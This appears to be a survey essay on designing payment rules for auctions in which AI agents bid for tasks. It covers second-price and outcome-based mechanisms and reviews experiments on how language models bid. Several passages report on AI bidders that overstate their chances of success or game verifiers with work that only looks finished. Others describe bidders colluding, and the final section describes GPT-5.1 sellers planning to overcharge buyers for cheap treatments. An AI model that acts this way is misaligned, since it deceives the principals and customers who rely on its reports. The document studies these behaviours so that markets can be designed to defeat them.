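# Mechanism design to keep task auctions among AI agents honest

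## How a task auction works and why bidders overpromise

In a task auction, a principal announces a task it wants done, collects bids, picks one and pays for the work. When the bidders are AI agents, each is a language model with its tools and instructions, run by an operator, which may be a person or a firm. A bid usually includes a price and the bidder's estimate of how likely it is to succeed. The principal has to choose based on those claims before there is any work to inspect, so a bidder that exaggerates can win a task it cannot do. Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules that lead to good outcomes even when participants act in their own interests and know things the rule-writer doesn't. For task auctions, this means finding rules for choosing and paying bidders that make exaggeration unprofitable.

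### From announcement to payment

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out the basic format of a task auction as a series of messages that a network of computers could use to share out work. The node that hands out a task is the "manager" and the node that takes it on is the "contractor". Any node can play either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces.

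Smith's worked example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 has processing power but no sensors. It broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (the node must have a sensor and sit in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of its three sensors. Node 25 ranks the bids and sends node 42 an award, which names the two sensors it should use. Node 42 does the work and sends back a report. Bids are binding, so a winning node must take the task.

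Smith's scheme has no prices, and its nodes have no reason to lie because they are parts of one cooperative system. Almost its only protection against failure is that the manager announces a task again if the contractor breaks down. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for language-model agents to outsource subtasks to one another at quoted prices, lists this simple handling of failure among the protocol's weaknesses.

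Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, ran a modern version in which bidders do quote prices and odds. Six models released in 2025 competed for 50 software tasks, each a real problem that someone had reported in an open-source Python project. The principal valued every task at 90 internal credits. Bidders had 90 seconds to submit an ask (the payment they wanted on success), a probability of success and an expected completion time. The principal then gave each bid a score:

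Score = p × (90 − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected running cost

where p is the probability the bidder stated. The highest positive score won. The winner had 900 seconds to deliver a single patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, with no chance to run the tests along the way. A check of the finished patch decided whether the work counted as done. Success earned the ask and failure incurred the penalty, after which the task went to a different model for one more try.

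The formula gives bidders a reason to overstate their probability of success. If a bidder asking for 40 credits raises its stated probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term rises from 25 to 45. The second term shrinks, because the principal multiplies the penalty by the stated chance of failure. The only deterrent is the penalty for an actual failure, which Fradkin and Krishnan made larger for bidders that had stated a higher probability.

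When bidders belong to different firms, they also need protection from each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) specifies messages for a sealed-bid auction among AI agents. Each bidder sends the auctioneer its bid and a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The auctioneer may not pass on any bid before the close. Each bidder then reveals the number behind its fingerprint, so nobody can change a bid late without being noticed. Each bid must include the task, the bidder, the bid value and the fingerprint. These rules protect bids from tampering but don't check whether the bidder can do the job.

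*SoK* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for trade among agents, divides the life of a task into discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. The auction takes place during negotiation, but whether the bidder's promise was accurate becomes clear only during verification, if at all. The result matters to the bidder only if settlement depends on it.

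### What the principal cannot see

Two gaps in the principal's knowledge make this difficult. Bidders have private information, since each may know its own costs and chance of success when the principal does not. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection: terms that suit the average bidder can attract the wrong ones. The principal also can't observe the winner's effort. The winner decides how much computation to use and how carefully to check its work, which creates a problem known as moral hazard.

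*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) captures both gaps in one small model. An agent has a type θ (its ability) and chooses an action a (its effort). The job's output, Z(θ, a), depends on both and on luck. The client sees neither θ nor a, so the contract can tie payment only to Z. The agent's gain is that payment minus the cost of its effort. Paying for something other than output creates its own distortions. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that charges by the token (the unit of text a model processes) has a reason to write long answers.

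Fradkin and Krishnan give two replies to the reasonable objection that AI agents have little private information because there are only a few leading models and the principal can test them. First, public knowledge about a model doesn't predict its success and cost on a particular task very well. For example, the principal may know that a model fixes 80% of bugs without knowing whether it will fix a particular one. Second, a bidder also has tools, data and instructions that its operator may keep private. It is harder to say whether the bidder itself knows if it will succeed on a particular task.

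A bidder's expected payoff is its average gain over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a bidder has a 0.9 chance of earning 100 and pays 60 in costs either way, its expected payoff is 90 − 60 = 30. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if no bidder can raise its expected payoff by misreporting what it knows. Such a mechanism works even if bidders don't value honesty, as long as they care about their payoff.

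### Three bidders for a task worth 210

*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2002) gives a small example of the problem. The principal values a completed task at 210 and a failed one at nothing. Each of the three bidders incurs its cost whether or not it succeeds. The expected net value of hiring a bidder is its success probability times 210, minus its cost. The last two columns of the table show each bidder's expected payoff from winning if the principal pays a fixed fee for success and nothing for failure.

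| Bidder | Cost | Success probability | Expected net value | Payoff at a fee of 150 | Payoff at a fee of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 | 50 | −35 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 | 75 | −1.5 |

Bidder 3 is the right choice. A principal that looked only at cost would take bidder 1, and one that looked only at reliability would take bidder 2. To find bidder 3, the principal needs to know every bidder's true cost and reliability.

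Now suppose the principal asks each bidder for its success probability, hires whoever claims the highest, and pays a fee of 150 on success. The winner's expected payoff is 150 times its true probability of success, minus its cost. A bidder's claim affects only whether it wins, and at this fee all three want to win, so all three claim a probability of 1. Bidder 2 happens to be telling the truth, but the principal can't tell. If the principal breaks the tie at random, the expected net value falls from 129 to about 105. Bidder 3 would be sure to lose if it admitted to 0.9, but claiming 1 gives it a one-in-three chance at an expected payoff of 75.

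Porter and colleagues make this argument for the case where costs are zero. It also holds for positive costs if the fee is high enough that every bidder wants the work, which here means above 100. Cutting the fee doesn't help. At 65, bidders 2 and 3 would lose money and stay away, leaving only bidder 1, the worst of the three, to claim certainty. Porter and colleagues restore truthful bidding with a different payment rule that bases the winner's pay on whether it succeeds and on what the next-best bidder was offering.

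### Three sources of inflated promises

Bidders engage in promise inflation when they claim more ability, quality or speed than they will deliver. This problem has at least three causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The overclaiming in the fixed-fee auction is deliberate. Bidder 1 knows its chance of success is 0.5 but reports 1 because doing so increases its expected payoff. A truthful mechanism removes this incentive problem, provided the bidder responds to payoffs and can work out which report is in its interest.

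A truthful mechanism gets bidders to report what they believe, but it does not correct sincere overconfidence. Suppose bidder 1 sincerely believes its chance is 0.9. It reports 0.9, the principal computes 0.9 × 210 − 30 = 159, and bidder 1 beats bidder 3's 129. The principal's actual expected value is only 75, even though nobody lied. In Zhang and colleagues' model, agents do not know their own type and have to pay for experiments to learn about it. In Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, one overconfident model crowded out bidders better suited to the work.

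Bidders can overpromise even when the auction doesn't reward lying, as *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) shows. A planner splits a question into steps, several models state how confident they are of solving each step, and the model with the best balance of confidence and cost gets it. The models earn nothing, but they still "hallucinate certainty", as Zhou and colleagues put it, by stating high confidence in wrong answers. Higher stakes would not obviously fix this. Agora instead corrects each stated confidence with a function fitted to results on earlier benchmarks, and can adjust that function when reliable feedback arrives.

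The remaining source of overpromising is work that only looks finished. The principal cares about the success probability, the chance that the bidder completes the task as the principal wants it. But payment depends on approval by a verifier, which is whatever test, model or person decides that the work counts as done. The chance of approval, called the pass probability, can be much higher than the success probability. Suppose bidder 1 completes the task half the time but gets its work past the verifier 95% of the time. A rule meant to pay for success then pays for passing, so the most profitable report is 0.95. The principal computes 0.95 × 210 − 30 = 169.5 and hires bidder 1 again. Bidder 1 may know its own abilities well and may be reporting the probability that the payment rule in effect rewards.

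Sun and colleagues describe the same gap in commercial form. The client locks its money in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. The provider delivers the work, an evaluator approves it, and the escrow pays out. Every component can work as designed while the approval gives little evidence of the work's quality. Fixing this takes a better verifier, or some other way for the principal to find out what it bought, rather than a better payment formula.

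The principal cannot tell deliberate overclaiming from honest overconfidence by its records, because in both cases a bidder might claim a 0.9 chance of success and succeed half the time. One possible test is to raise the fine for failure. A strategic bidder should then lower its claims, while a sincere one should keep stating the same probability, though it might ask for a higher price. The records count work that only looks finished as a success, and the problem comes to light when someone relies on the work and it fails.

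### What counts as payment

The argument so far assumes that the winner receives something that influences how it bids. A human contractor receives money, but what an AI agent receives depends on who runs the auction.

Inside one organisation, payments can be just bookkeeping entries. In Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, the 90 credits served to rank bids, while the principal chose the assignments and covered the models' running costs. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore call the system market-like rather than a market. An organisation could also reward bidders with compute, for example by giving a bidder with a good record a larger budget on its next task.

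A platform can also reward good work with future jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated gig market in which language models bid for jobs and a platform picks winners by price and public reputation. In most of the experiments, the winner receives its full price however well it performs, but poor work lowers its reputation and makes later jobs harder to win. In a variant, the platform multiplies the price by a quality score between 0 and 1, so a winner that bid 40 and scored 0.5 receives 20.

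Earnings can also serve as a training signal. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Eisenstein (2026) had self-interested agents handle multi-step tasks through a sequence of auctions, using bidding algorithms that learn. The agents learned to shade their bids, i.e. to bid less than the full value of winning to keep a profit. Because payments change the bidder itself, they can influence its behavior in a way that credits in a ledger may not. Any reward for exaggeration therefore also trains the bidder to exaggerate.

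Firms pay each other in money. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace in June 2026 where AI agents hire and pay each other automatically. It builds on OKX's technology for paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Even when an agent holds the wallet, the gains and losses fall on its operator, who can respond to a run of fines by switching models, rewriting the instructions or leaving the market. The model that writes the next bid may have no record of the fines, in which case it will bid as it did before until the operator steps in.

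## Truthful payments when bidders can fail

With a fixed fee for success, all three bidders in the example claimed they were certain to succeed. Auction theory's standard way to get honest bids is to base the winner's price on the competing bids rather than on its own. This works well for costs but fails for success probabilities, and the known fix requires the principal to fine a winner that doesn't deliver.

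### The second-price auction

Suppose for now that every bidder always succeeds, so the principal only needs to find the cheapest one. The obvious auction gives the task to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. A bidder with a cost of 60 would not bid 60, because winning would leave it no profit. It would bid higher, by an amount that depends on its guesses about its rivals, and if it guesses badly, the task can go to a bidder with a higher cost.

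Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), proposed that the lowest bidder win but be paid the second-lowest bid. The principal can also set a ceiling at V, the task's value to it. If only one bid is below V, the winner receives V.

To prove that bidding one's true cost is optimal, take a bidder with cost c, and let m be the lowest rival bid, or the ceiling if that is lower. The bidder wins if it bids below m, and winning earns it m − c, so its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it earns from winning. It wants to win when m is above c and to lose when m is below c. Bidding exactly c achieves this for every m, whereas bidding higher risks losing profitable work and bidding lower risks winning work at a loss.

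The bidder doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do, or even assume that they are honest. Game theorists call a strategy dominant when it is best whatever the others do.

In the running example, bidder 1 wins with a bid of 30 and receives 60, bidder 3's cost. Although every bid was honest, the principal hires the worst of the three bidders, and the expected net value is 75 instead of the 129 that bidder 3 offers.

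Paying the winner only if it succeeds doesn't help. A bidder then breaks even when the price times its success probability equals its cost, so the honest asks are 60 for bidder 1, 100 for bidder 2 and about 67 for bidder 3. Bidder 1 wins again. The principal saves the fee when bidder 1 fails, but it loses a result worth 210, and none of the asks reflect that loss.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

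In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised Vickrey's idea to decisions with many possible outcomes. In the resulting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each party reports how much it would gain or lose from every outcome, and the principal picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each party then receives:

Payment = what the others gain from the chosen outcome − the most the others could have gained without this party

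Both amounts come from the others' reports. Adding the party's own gain makes its payoff everyone's total gain minus an amount the party can't influence, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The principal is already trying to maximise that total, and a false report can only mislead the principal.

The second-price auction is a special case, in which "the others" include the principal. If bidder 1 were certain to complete the task at a cost of 30, the others would gain 210 from hiring it. Without bidder 1, the principal would hire the bidder with a cost of 60, for a gain of 150. Bidder 1's payment would therefore be 210 − 150 = 60, the second-lowest bid.

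Vickrey had already described payments of this kind for a public agency that buys and resells a commodity. He objected that the agency would pay out more than it took in and that suppliers would profit from merging, and he doubted that anyone could justify the full scheme.

### Why reported probabilities break the formula

A seemingly simple way to account for reliability is to ask each bidder for its success probability as well as its cost. The principal ranks bidders by declared net value (the stated probability times V, minus the stated cost) and applies the VCG formula. Let W be the best declared net value without the winner, or zero if no other bidder is worth hiring. The principal then pays the winner its stated probability times V, minus W.

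The winner can now gain by exaggerating, because its payment depends on its own claim. Suppose bidder 3's rivals are honest, so W is bidder 2's 110. If bidder 3 claims a 0.9 chance of success, it receives 0.9 × 210 − 110 = 79 and keeps 19 after its cost of 60. If it claims 1, it receives 100 and keeps 40 for the same work and the same real chance of success. Bidder 1 has even more to gain. It loses the auction if it is honest, but claiming 1 raises its declared net value to 180, which beats bidder 3's 129. It then receives 210 − 129 = 81 whether or not it succeeds.

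So all three bidders claim a success probability of 1. Their declared net values become 180, 110 and 150, and bidder 1 wins and receives 210 − 150 = 60. The auction on cost alone has the same winner and price, so the principal has learned nothing by asking for probabilities.

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008), the extended version of the paper with the three bidders, explains why the VCG argument fails here. The argument requires each party's gain to depend only on the chosen outcome and that party's own private information, but the principal's gain also depends on the true reliability of the bidder it hires, which only the bidder knows.

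*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) gives an extreme case. A carrier can deliver a package alone with probability 0.5. It is certain to deliver the package if a partner brings it halfway, but this partner always fails on its own leg. If the partner claims a success probability above 0.5, the principal chooses the joint route and, under the simplest version of the formula, pays the partner in proportion to its claim, even though the package never arrives.

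### Paying on the outcome

Porter and colleagues keep the ranking and change one term of the payment. They replace the value that the winner promised with the value it delivers:

- If the winner succeeds, it receives V − W.
- If the winner fails, it receives −W, which means that it pays a fine of W.

The table shows what each of the three bidders would face if it won, by honest or dishonest means, against rivals that report truthfully.

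| Winner | W | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 129 | 81 | −129 | −54 |
| Bidder 2 | 129 | 81 | −129 | −19 |
| Bidder 3 | 110 | 100 | −110 | 19 |

Only bidder 3 expects to profit from winning the task. Its expected payment is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 = 79, which leaves 19 after its cost. Bidder 1 can still win by claiming it is certain to succeed, but it would then have even odds of receiving 81 or paying 129. It would lose 24 on average, or 54 after its cost of 30.

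The rule works as if the winner buys the project from the principal for W and then owns the result, which is worth V if the work succeeds. Each bidder values the project at its own probability of success times V, minus its cost of doing the work. The principal is in effect selling the project in a second-price auction, so Vickrey's argument applies.

To prove this, let p be the bidder's true success probability and c its true cost, and write s = pV − c for its true net value. If the bidder wins, it expects

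p(V − W) + (1 − p)(−W) − c = pV − c − W = s − W

A losing bidder gets nothing. A bidder's report affects whether it wins, but not s or W. It gains from winning exactly when s is above W, and a truthful report makes it win in exactly those cases. This holds whether or not the other bidders are honest, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

An honest bidder also never expects to lose by taking part, since it wins only when s is at least W. The task goes to the bidder with the highest expected net value. The principal never loses. If bidder 3 succeeds, the principal gains 210 and pays 100; if bidder 3 fails, it gains nothing and collects 110. The principal ends up with 110 either way because the winner bears all the risk.

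The rule also leads the winner to choose the level of effort the principal would choose. Once a bidder has won, W is fixed and the bidder can affect only pV − c. It will spend more on computation or checking as long as this raises the expected value of the result by more than it costs. Porter and colleagues note that for the same reason a winner doesn't gain by failing on purpose.

For several independent tasks, the principal can run one such auction per task. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a company outsources a project worth 300. One contractor would spend 100 and have an 80% chance of success, for an expected net value of 140. Another would spend 80 and have a 70% chance, for an expected net value of 130. The first contractor wins, receives 170 if it succeeds and pays 130 if it fails. Its expected profit is 10, the difference between the two net values.

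Porter and colleagues (2002) point out that removing the fine brings the original problem back. If attempting the task costs nothing and payments never fall below zero, a bidder can't lose by winning, so it will claim to be certain of success. The principal could give every bidder a lump sum large enough to cover any fine, but they reject this because the payments would become unacceptably high.

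Truthfulness has a narrow meaning here because only the declared net value matters. Bidder 3 could report a probability of 1 and a cost of 81 with the same result as reporting 0.9 and 60. Any exaggeration that leaves the winner unchanged also carries no penalty. The principal learns who should do the work, but it needs a proper scoring rule to get an honest forecast.

### What the proof takes for granted

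The guarantee rests on several premises:

- Each bidder knows its own cost and success probability.
- Each bidder maximises its expected payoff and doesn't mind risk.
- The principal can collect the fine.
- The principal can tell whether the task succeeded.
- Bidders don't coordinate their bids.

The premise that bidders know their own chances of success is the most doubtful one for AI agents. If bidder 1 sincerely but wrongly puts its chance at 0.9, it still wins under this rule. It expects to earn 159 − 129 = 30 but loses 54 on average. The principal still ends up with 129 because the fines cover its losses, but the task has gone to the wrong bidder.

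Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation in the Presence of Execution Uncertainty*, call this premise a serious drawback and add that a bidder may believe it has succeeded when the principal thinks it has failed. Their mechanism combines the bidder's own estimate with reports from others who have dealt with it. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, study a related problem in which players report how long their jobs will take and a scheduler fits in as many as possible before a deadline. A truthful mechanism achieves the best possible result if the players know their job lengths exactly, but with even a little uncertainty, no mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of that result.

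The platform can also estimate bidders' reliability itself instead of asking them to report it. *IEMAS* (2026) describes an auction for language-model agents in which the platform uses its own model to predict each agent's cost, speed and performance before the bidding. This avoids false claims about reliability, but the platform loses any information bidders have about themselves that its model doesn't capture.

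The premise about risk matters because a bidder can lose much more than it usually gains. Nine times out of ten, bidder 3 gains 40, and the tenth time it loses 170, counting its costs. An operator with thousands of tasks can ignore this risk, but a small one might prefer not to bid, or might be unable to pay. If bidder 1 did not pay its fine, claiming to be certain of success would earn it 10.5 on average instead of losing it 54. Bidders 2 and 3 also have a reason to coordinate, because bidder 3 would gain 35 if bidder 2 agreed not to bid, and they could share that gain.

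The principal has to be trustworthy too. If it declares good work a failure, it keeps a result worth 210 and collects a fine of 110. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the principal to commit publicly to its evaluation method before the bidding starts. The payment systems that agents already use don't solve these problems. Sun and colleagues observe that protocols such as x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol authorise payments on agreed terms but don't protect the decision that led to the agreement.

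Chen and colleagues also work out what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They study routing, where a service sends each user's question to one of several language models, and use Porter and colleagues' payment with the verifier's verdict in place of true success. The proof still holds, but each bidder's best report now reflects its belief about its probability of passing the verifier's check rather than of truly succeeding.

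The principal is no longer fully insured, because its expected payoff is W + V × (success probability − pass probability). If bidder 1 has a pass probability of 0.95 and a success probability of 0.5, it wins and expects to earn 40.5, while the principal expects only 129 − 210 × 0.45 = 34.5. An overly strict verifier doesn't expose the principal to this loss, but it can still lead to the wrong choice of bidder.

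Chen and colleagues put a limit on the damage to total value:

Expected loss ≤ 2 × V × L × (verifier error + bidder error)

Both errors are root-mean-square averages, measured on a scale of how far a model's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. L is the maximum rate at which the chance of success changes along that scale. The bound is reassuring when both errors are small, but it assumes that the verifier's errors don't depend on what the bidder does. This assumption fails when a bidder is trying to exploit those errors.

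Their proof also assumes that a bidder wouldn't change its estimate of its own chances if it saw the rival bids. Agents built on the same few models may well violate this assumption, since low bids from the others would suggest that the question is hard. Chen and colleagues show that the violation does limited harm, because a bidder whose estimate would shift by at most δ can gain at most V × δ by misreporting.

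In tests on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the mechanism gave a better trade-off between quality and cost than five centralised routers on all six benchmarks. The margin was sometimes small. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 0.785 against 0.783 for the best rival. Small neural networks trained to predict each model's accuracy produced the bids. Because no model chose its own bid, the tests measured how well the auction assigns questions when bids are honest, but did not measure whether AI bidders would be honest.

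### Projects with several steps

Most of what principals want from AI agents involves several tasks that depend on one another. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes recorded runs of tool-using language-model agents and extracts from each run a graph of which stages depend on which. Porter and colleagues proved that when tasks depend on one another, no payment rule can have all four properties of the single-task auction: truth-telling as a dominant strategy, no expected loss for honest bidders, no expected loss for the principal, and the best allocation.

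One proof concerns tasks that are valuable only together. Suppose a principal wants a database and a program that reads from it, worth 3 as a pair and nothing separately. One bidder can build only the database and another only the program, each with certainty and at no cost. Under the outcome-based rule, each bidder receives 3 because the project is worth nothing without that bidder, so the principal pays 6 for something worth 3.

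No other rule avoids this. Suppose the database builder's cost were 2 instead of 0. The project would still be worth doing, so the rule would have to hire this bidder and pay it at least 2. But then the bidder must also receive at least 2 when its cost is 0, or it would claim a cost of 2. The same reasoning applies to the other bidder, so the principal pays at least 4. If the principal accepts the risk of a loss, the other three properties still hold.

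The other proof concerns tasks that depend on each other, where one step can't start until an earlier one has succeeded. The earlier bidder's true reliability then affects whether the later bidder gets to work, and so whether it has any costs. Porter and colleagues show that the four properties are then incompatible even when the values of the tasks simply add up. If the tasks are also valuable only in combination, as in most software projects, the principal can't keep the other three properties by accepting a loss and has to give up dominant truth-telling.

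A principal could avoid both results by auctioning the whole project to a single bidder. This loses the benefits of specialisation, and the fine has to cover the entire project. If the winner hires subcontractors, it faces the same two problems.

VCG-style payments are truthful only if the principal finds the exact best allocation, and approximate solutions usually weaken the incentive to report truthfully. The principal can allocate a single task by comparing the bids, but the computation can become intractable when tasks interact. Ramchurn and colleagues could solve cases with 6 tasks and 50 agents within minutes, but 8 tasks and 70 agents took hours.

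### Honest as long as the others are

Porter and colleagues respond by settling for a weaker requirement, ex-post equilibrium, in which truth-telling is each bidder's best strategy if the others are also truthful, whatever the bidders' abilities turn out to be. Their modified rule achieves this for dependent tasks by basing each bidder's payment on which steps succeeded across the whole project, not just the bidder's own steps.

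In their example, a delivery is worth 20 and each attempt at a leg costs 1. Bidder A can try a direct route, with a 10% chance of success, or the first leg of a longer route, with a 50% chance. Bidder B can carry the package over the second leg, also with a 50% chance. The principal chooses the longer route because its expected net value is 3.5, compared with 1 for the direct route. Bidder B receives 18 if the package arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't, even if A fails and B never starts. If A was honest, B expects to earn 2.5.

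If A's true chance on the first leg is zero, B pays 2 every time. B would do better to claim that it can't carry the package at all, which sends the job to the direct route and leaves B with nothing to pay. So honesty makes sense for B only to the extent that it trusts A. If one agent in a market habitually exaggerates, the others have a reason to misreport too. Porter and colleagues also don't know whether this version still works if bidders fail deliberately, since a bidder with several steps could fail an early one to save the cost of the rest.

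If the principal can check afterwards what each bidder actually spent, Porter and colleagues have it reimburse those costs and give every bidder, including the losers, a small share of the realised net value. With a 5% share in the running example, bidder 1 expects a bonus of 6.45 if bidder 3 does the work, but only 3.75 if bidder 1 wins the task by lying. The largest loss for any bidder is 3, whereas the earlier fines exceeded 100. This version also works when tasks depend on one another.

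The incentives are correspondingly weak, and a winner bears only 5% of the cost of any computation it wastes. A company that runs its own agents can see their costs on its bills, as the principal could in Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, but an outside firm's costs are harder to check.

Zhao and colleagues showed that outcome-based payments are truthful in this weaker sense, for all combinations of participants, if and only if everyone values an uncertain result at its average. A 90% chance of success must be worth exactly 0.9 times the value of success plus 0.1 times the value of failure. Someone who needs a taxi to catch a flight doesn't think this way, and would pay a lot to raise the chance from 90% to 100%. If even one participant has such preferences, somebody can gain by misreporting in some cases, though not necessarily that participant. The same condition applies when the principal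 combines several parties' opinions of a bidder, and a weighted average of the opinions satisfies it.

In *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, Conitzer and Vidali (2014) study bidders that are uncertain how long a task will take. Each unit of time a bidder works costs it 1, and the principal can move the task from one bidder to another before it is finished. If payments depend only on the reports, a bidder gains by overstating its speed. It can also gain by not working when its turn comes, since it avoids the cost and is paid the same.

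Their preferred rule pays only the bidder that finishes, and the payment equals the time the others would still have needed, according to their own reports. Suppose one bidder has a 50% chance of finishing in any given hour and another has a 20% chance, so they need 2 and 5 hours on average. The faster bidder gets the task and receives 5 on finishing, for an average gain of 3 after subtracting its own 2 hours. If the slower bidder won the task by claiming a 60% chance, it would receive 2 for work that takes it 5 hours on average, for an average loss of 3.

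Truth-telling is again an ex-post equilibrium, and no bidder pays a fine. Bidders are deterred from exaggerating because they put in unpaid time when they are slower than they claimed. This deterrent is only as large as the bidder's running costs, so it is weak for an agent that can make an attempt for almost nothing.

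## Whether AI bidders respond to payments and fines

Under the outcome-based rule, bidder 1 would lose 54 on average by claiming to be certain of success. The expected loss deters this claim only if the bidder tries to avoid losing money. Economists assume that bidders do, because people and firms generally prefer more money to less. An AI agent may have no such preference, so something has to make its behavior depend on the payment.

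Payments and fines may affect an AI agent's bids in three ways. An agent instructed to pursue the payoff may read the rules and work out which bid pays best. Training or selection may favor agents that earn more, whether or not they understand the auction. The operator, who bears the loss, may also intervene. Most experiments so far have tested whether agents can reason about the rules.

### Bids against a known optimum

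Auction experiments usually sell a prize instead of buying work, and each bidder knows what the prize is worth to it. In a second-price auction for a prize, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a bidder does best by bidding exactly its value. Bidding below value corresponds to asking above cost in a task auction.

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three GPT-4 bidders compete for prizes worth between 0 and 99 to each of them, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. In the second-price auction, only 22% of bids equalled the bidder's value, while 66% were lower and 12% higher. In the human experiment used for comparison, a similar share of bids (27%) were truthful, but 67% were too high. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, each of three such bidders should in theory bid two-thirds of its value. GPT-4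 tended to bid more than that, as people do.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) examines why models miss the best bid by having four older models write a short plan before each bid. In second-price auctions with values up to 49, the models' average bids fell short of value by between 0.5 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 5.3 (Gemma 3 27B). Many plans followed the logic of a first-price auction, which is to bid below value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o stated such a plan in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. Its plans changed little when the payment rule changed, which comes close to directly contradicting the premise that AI bidders respond to incentives.

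Newer models did much better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too, until Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids. It then often wrongly treated the auction as a first-price one, derived the correct formula for that auction, and missed its value by 8.7 on average. The two GPT-5 models bid well under both wordings.

A first-price auction is a harder test because the bidder has to calculate the best bid. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) tested 25 models from five companies against a single rival whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b/300 and earns v − b if it wins, so its expected payoff is (v − b) × b/300, which is highest when b is half of v. Seventeen models bid exactly half at every value tested, up to 300. The other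 eight were mostly older or smaller models, but they included Claude Opus 4.8.

Dube also put five of the models in a second-price auction, and all five bid their full value. One of them, GPT-4o, had bid below its value in Zhu and colleagues' auctions. The difference may come from the prompts, since Dube told the models to weight the surplus from winning by the chance of winning.

An auction can pick the right winner even when agents bid inaccurately. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two small models in 30 truthful auctions each. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value every time and Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, yet the right bidder won all 60 auctions. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 when the true value was 90, but the next-highest value was only 65. If the rivals' values had been closer to 90, the same errors would have given the prize to the wrong bidder.

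How well AI agents bid also depends on their computing budgets. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on choosing bids from a table of the estimated chance of winning at each price. Their wrong answers tended toward the highest bid available, sometimes after their own working had ranked a different option first. When allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, five of the six closed at least 91% of the gap between a model that didn't reason and an exact calculator. A bidder may therefore bid badly simply because it has to answer quickly and with little computation.

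The principal can make the best bid easier to find by using an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises in steps and each bidder only says whether it is still in. The optimal strategy is the same as in a sealed second-price auction, but the clock format cut Gemma's average shortfall from 5.3 to 0.3 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A principal could run the outcome-based rule for task auctions the same way, raising W in steps and asking each bidder whether it would still take the task for a payment of 210 − W on success and a fine of W on failure. Each bidder would still need to know its own chance of success.

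The bidders in these tests knew what the prize was worth to them. In a task auction, part of the value is often unknown and the same for every bidder, such as how hard the bug is to fix. The most optimistic bidder then tends to win, and it loses money unless it allowed for this when bidding, a problem economists call the winner's curse. In Shah and colleagues' test of this problem, every bidder received a noisy estimate of the same underlying value. GPT-4 bidders did not adjust for the winner's curse, and the median winner's profit fell as the number of bidders rose from two to six. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents also overpaid when their estimates were high, although feedback from past auctions reduced the problem. A principal who invites more bidders can therefore get more inflated promises even if no bidder lies.

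### Sellers who know more than their customers

A bidder can also cheat after it has won the work. Erlei and Meub (2026) tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using a simulated market for expert services in which GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or large, and only sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a full treatment costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who pays whether or not the treatment works. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

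In the basic version, nothing stops a seller from giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the full one. In one-shot markets, GPT-5.1 sellers always planned to do this, whether they were instructed to maximise their own payoff or given no objective. The prompt included a reminder that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the problem, which may have encouraged them.

They were much worse at setting prices. In theory, competition should push the price of the full treatment down to 3. Sellers with no stated objective charged 8 on average, so a buyer who expected to be cheated would lose 3 by entering (half of 10, minus 8). No buyer entered, and the sellers earned nothing. GPT-5.1 found the profitable choice when it only had to compare two costs, but not when it had to anticipate how buyers would react.

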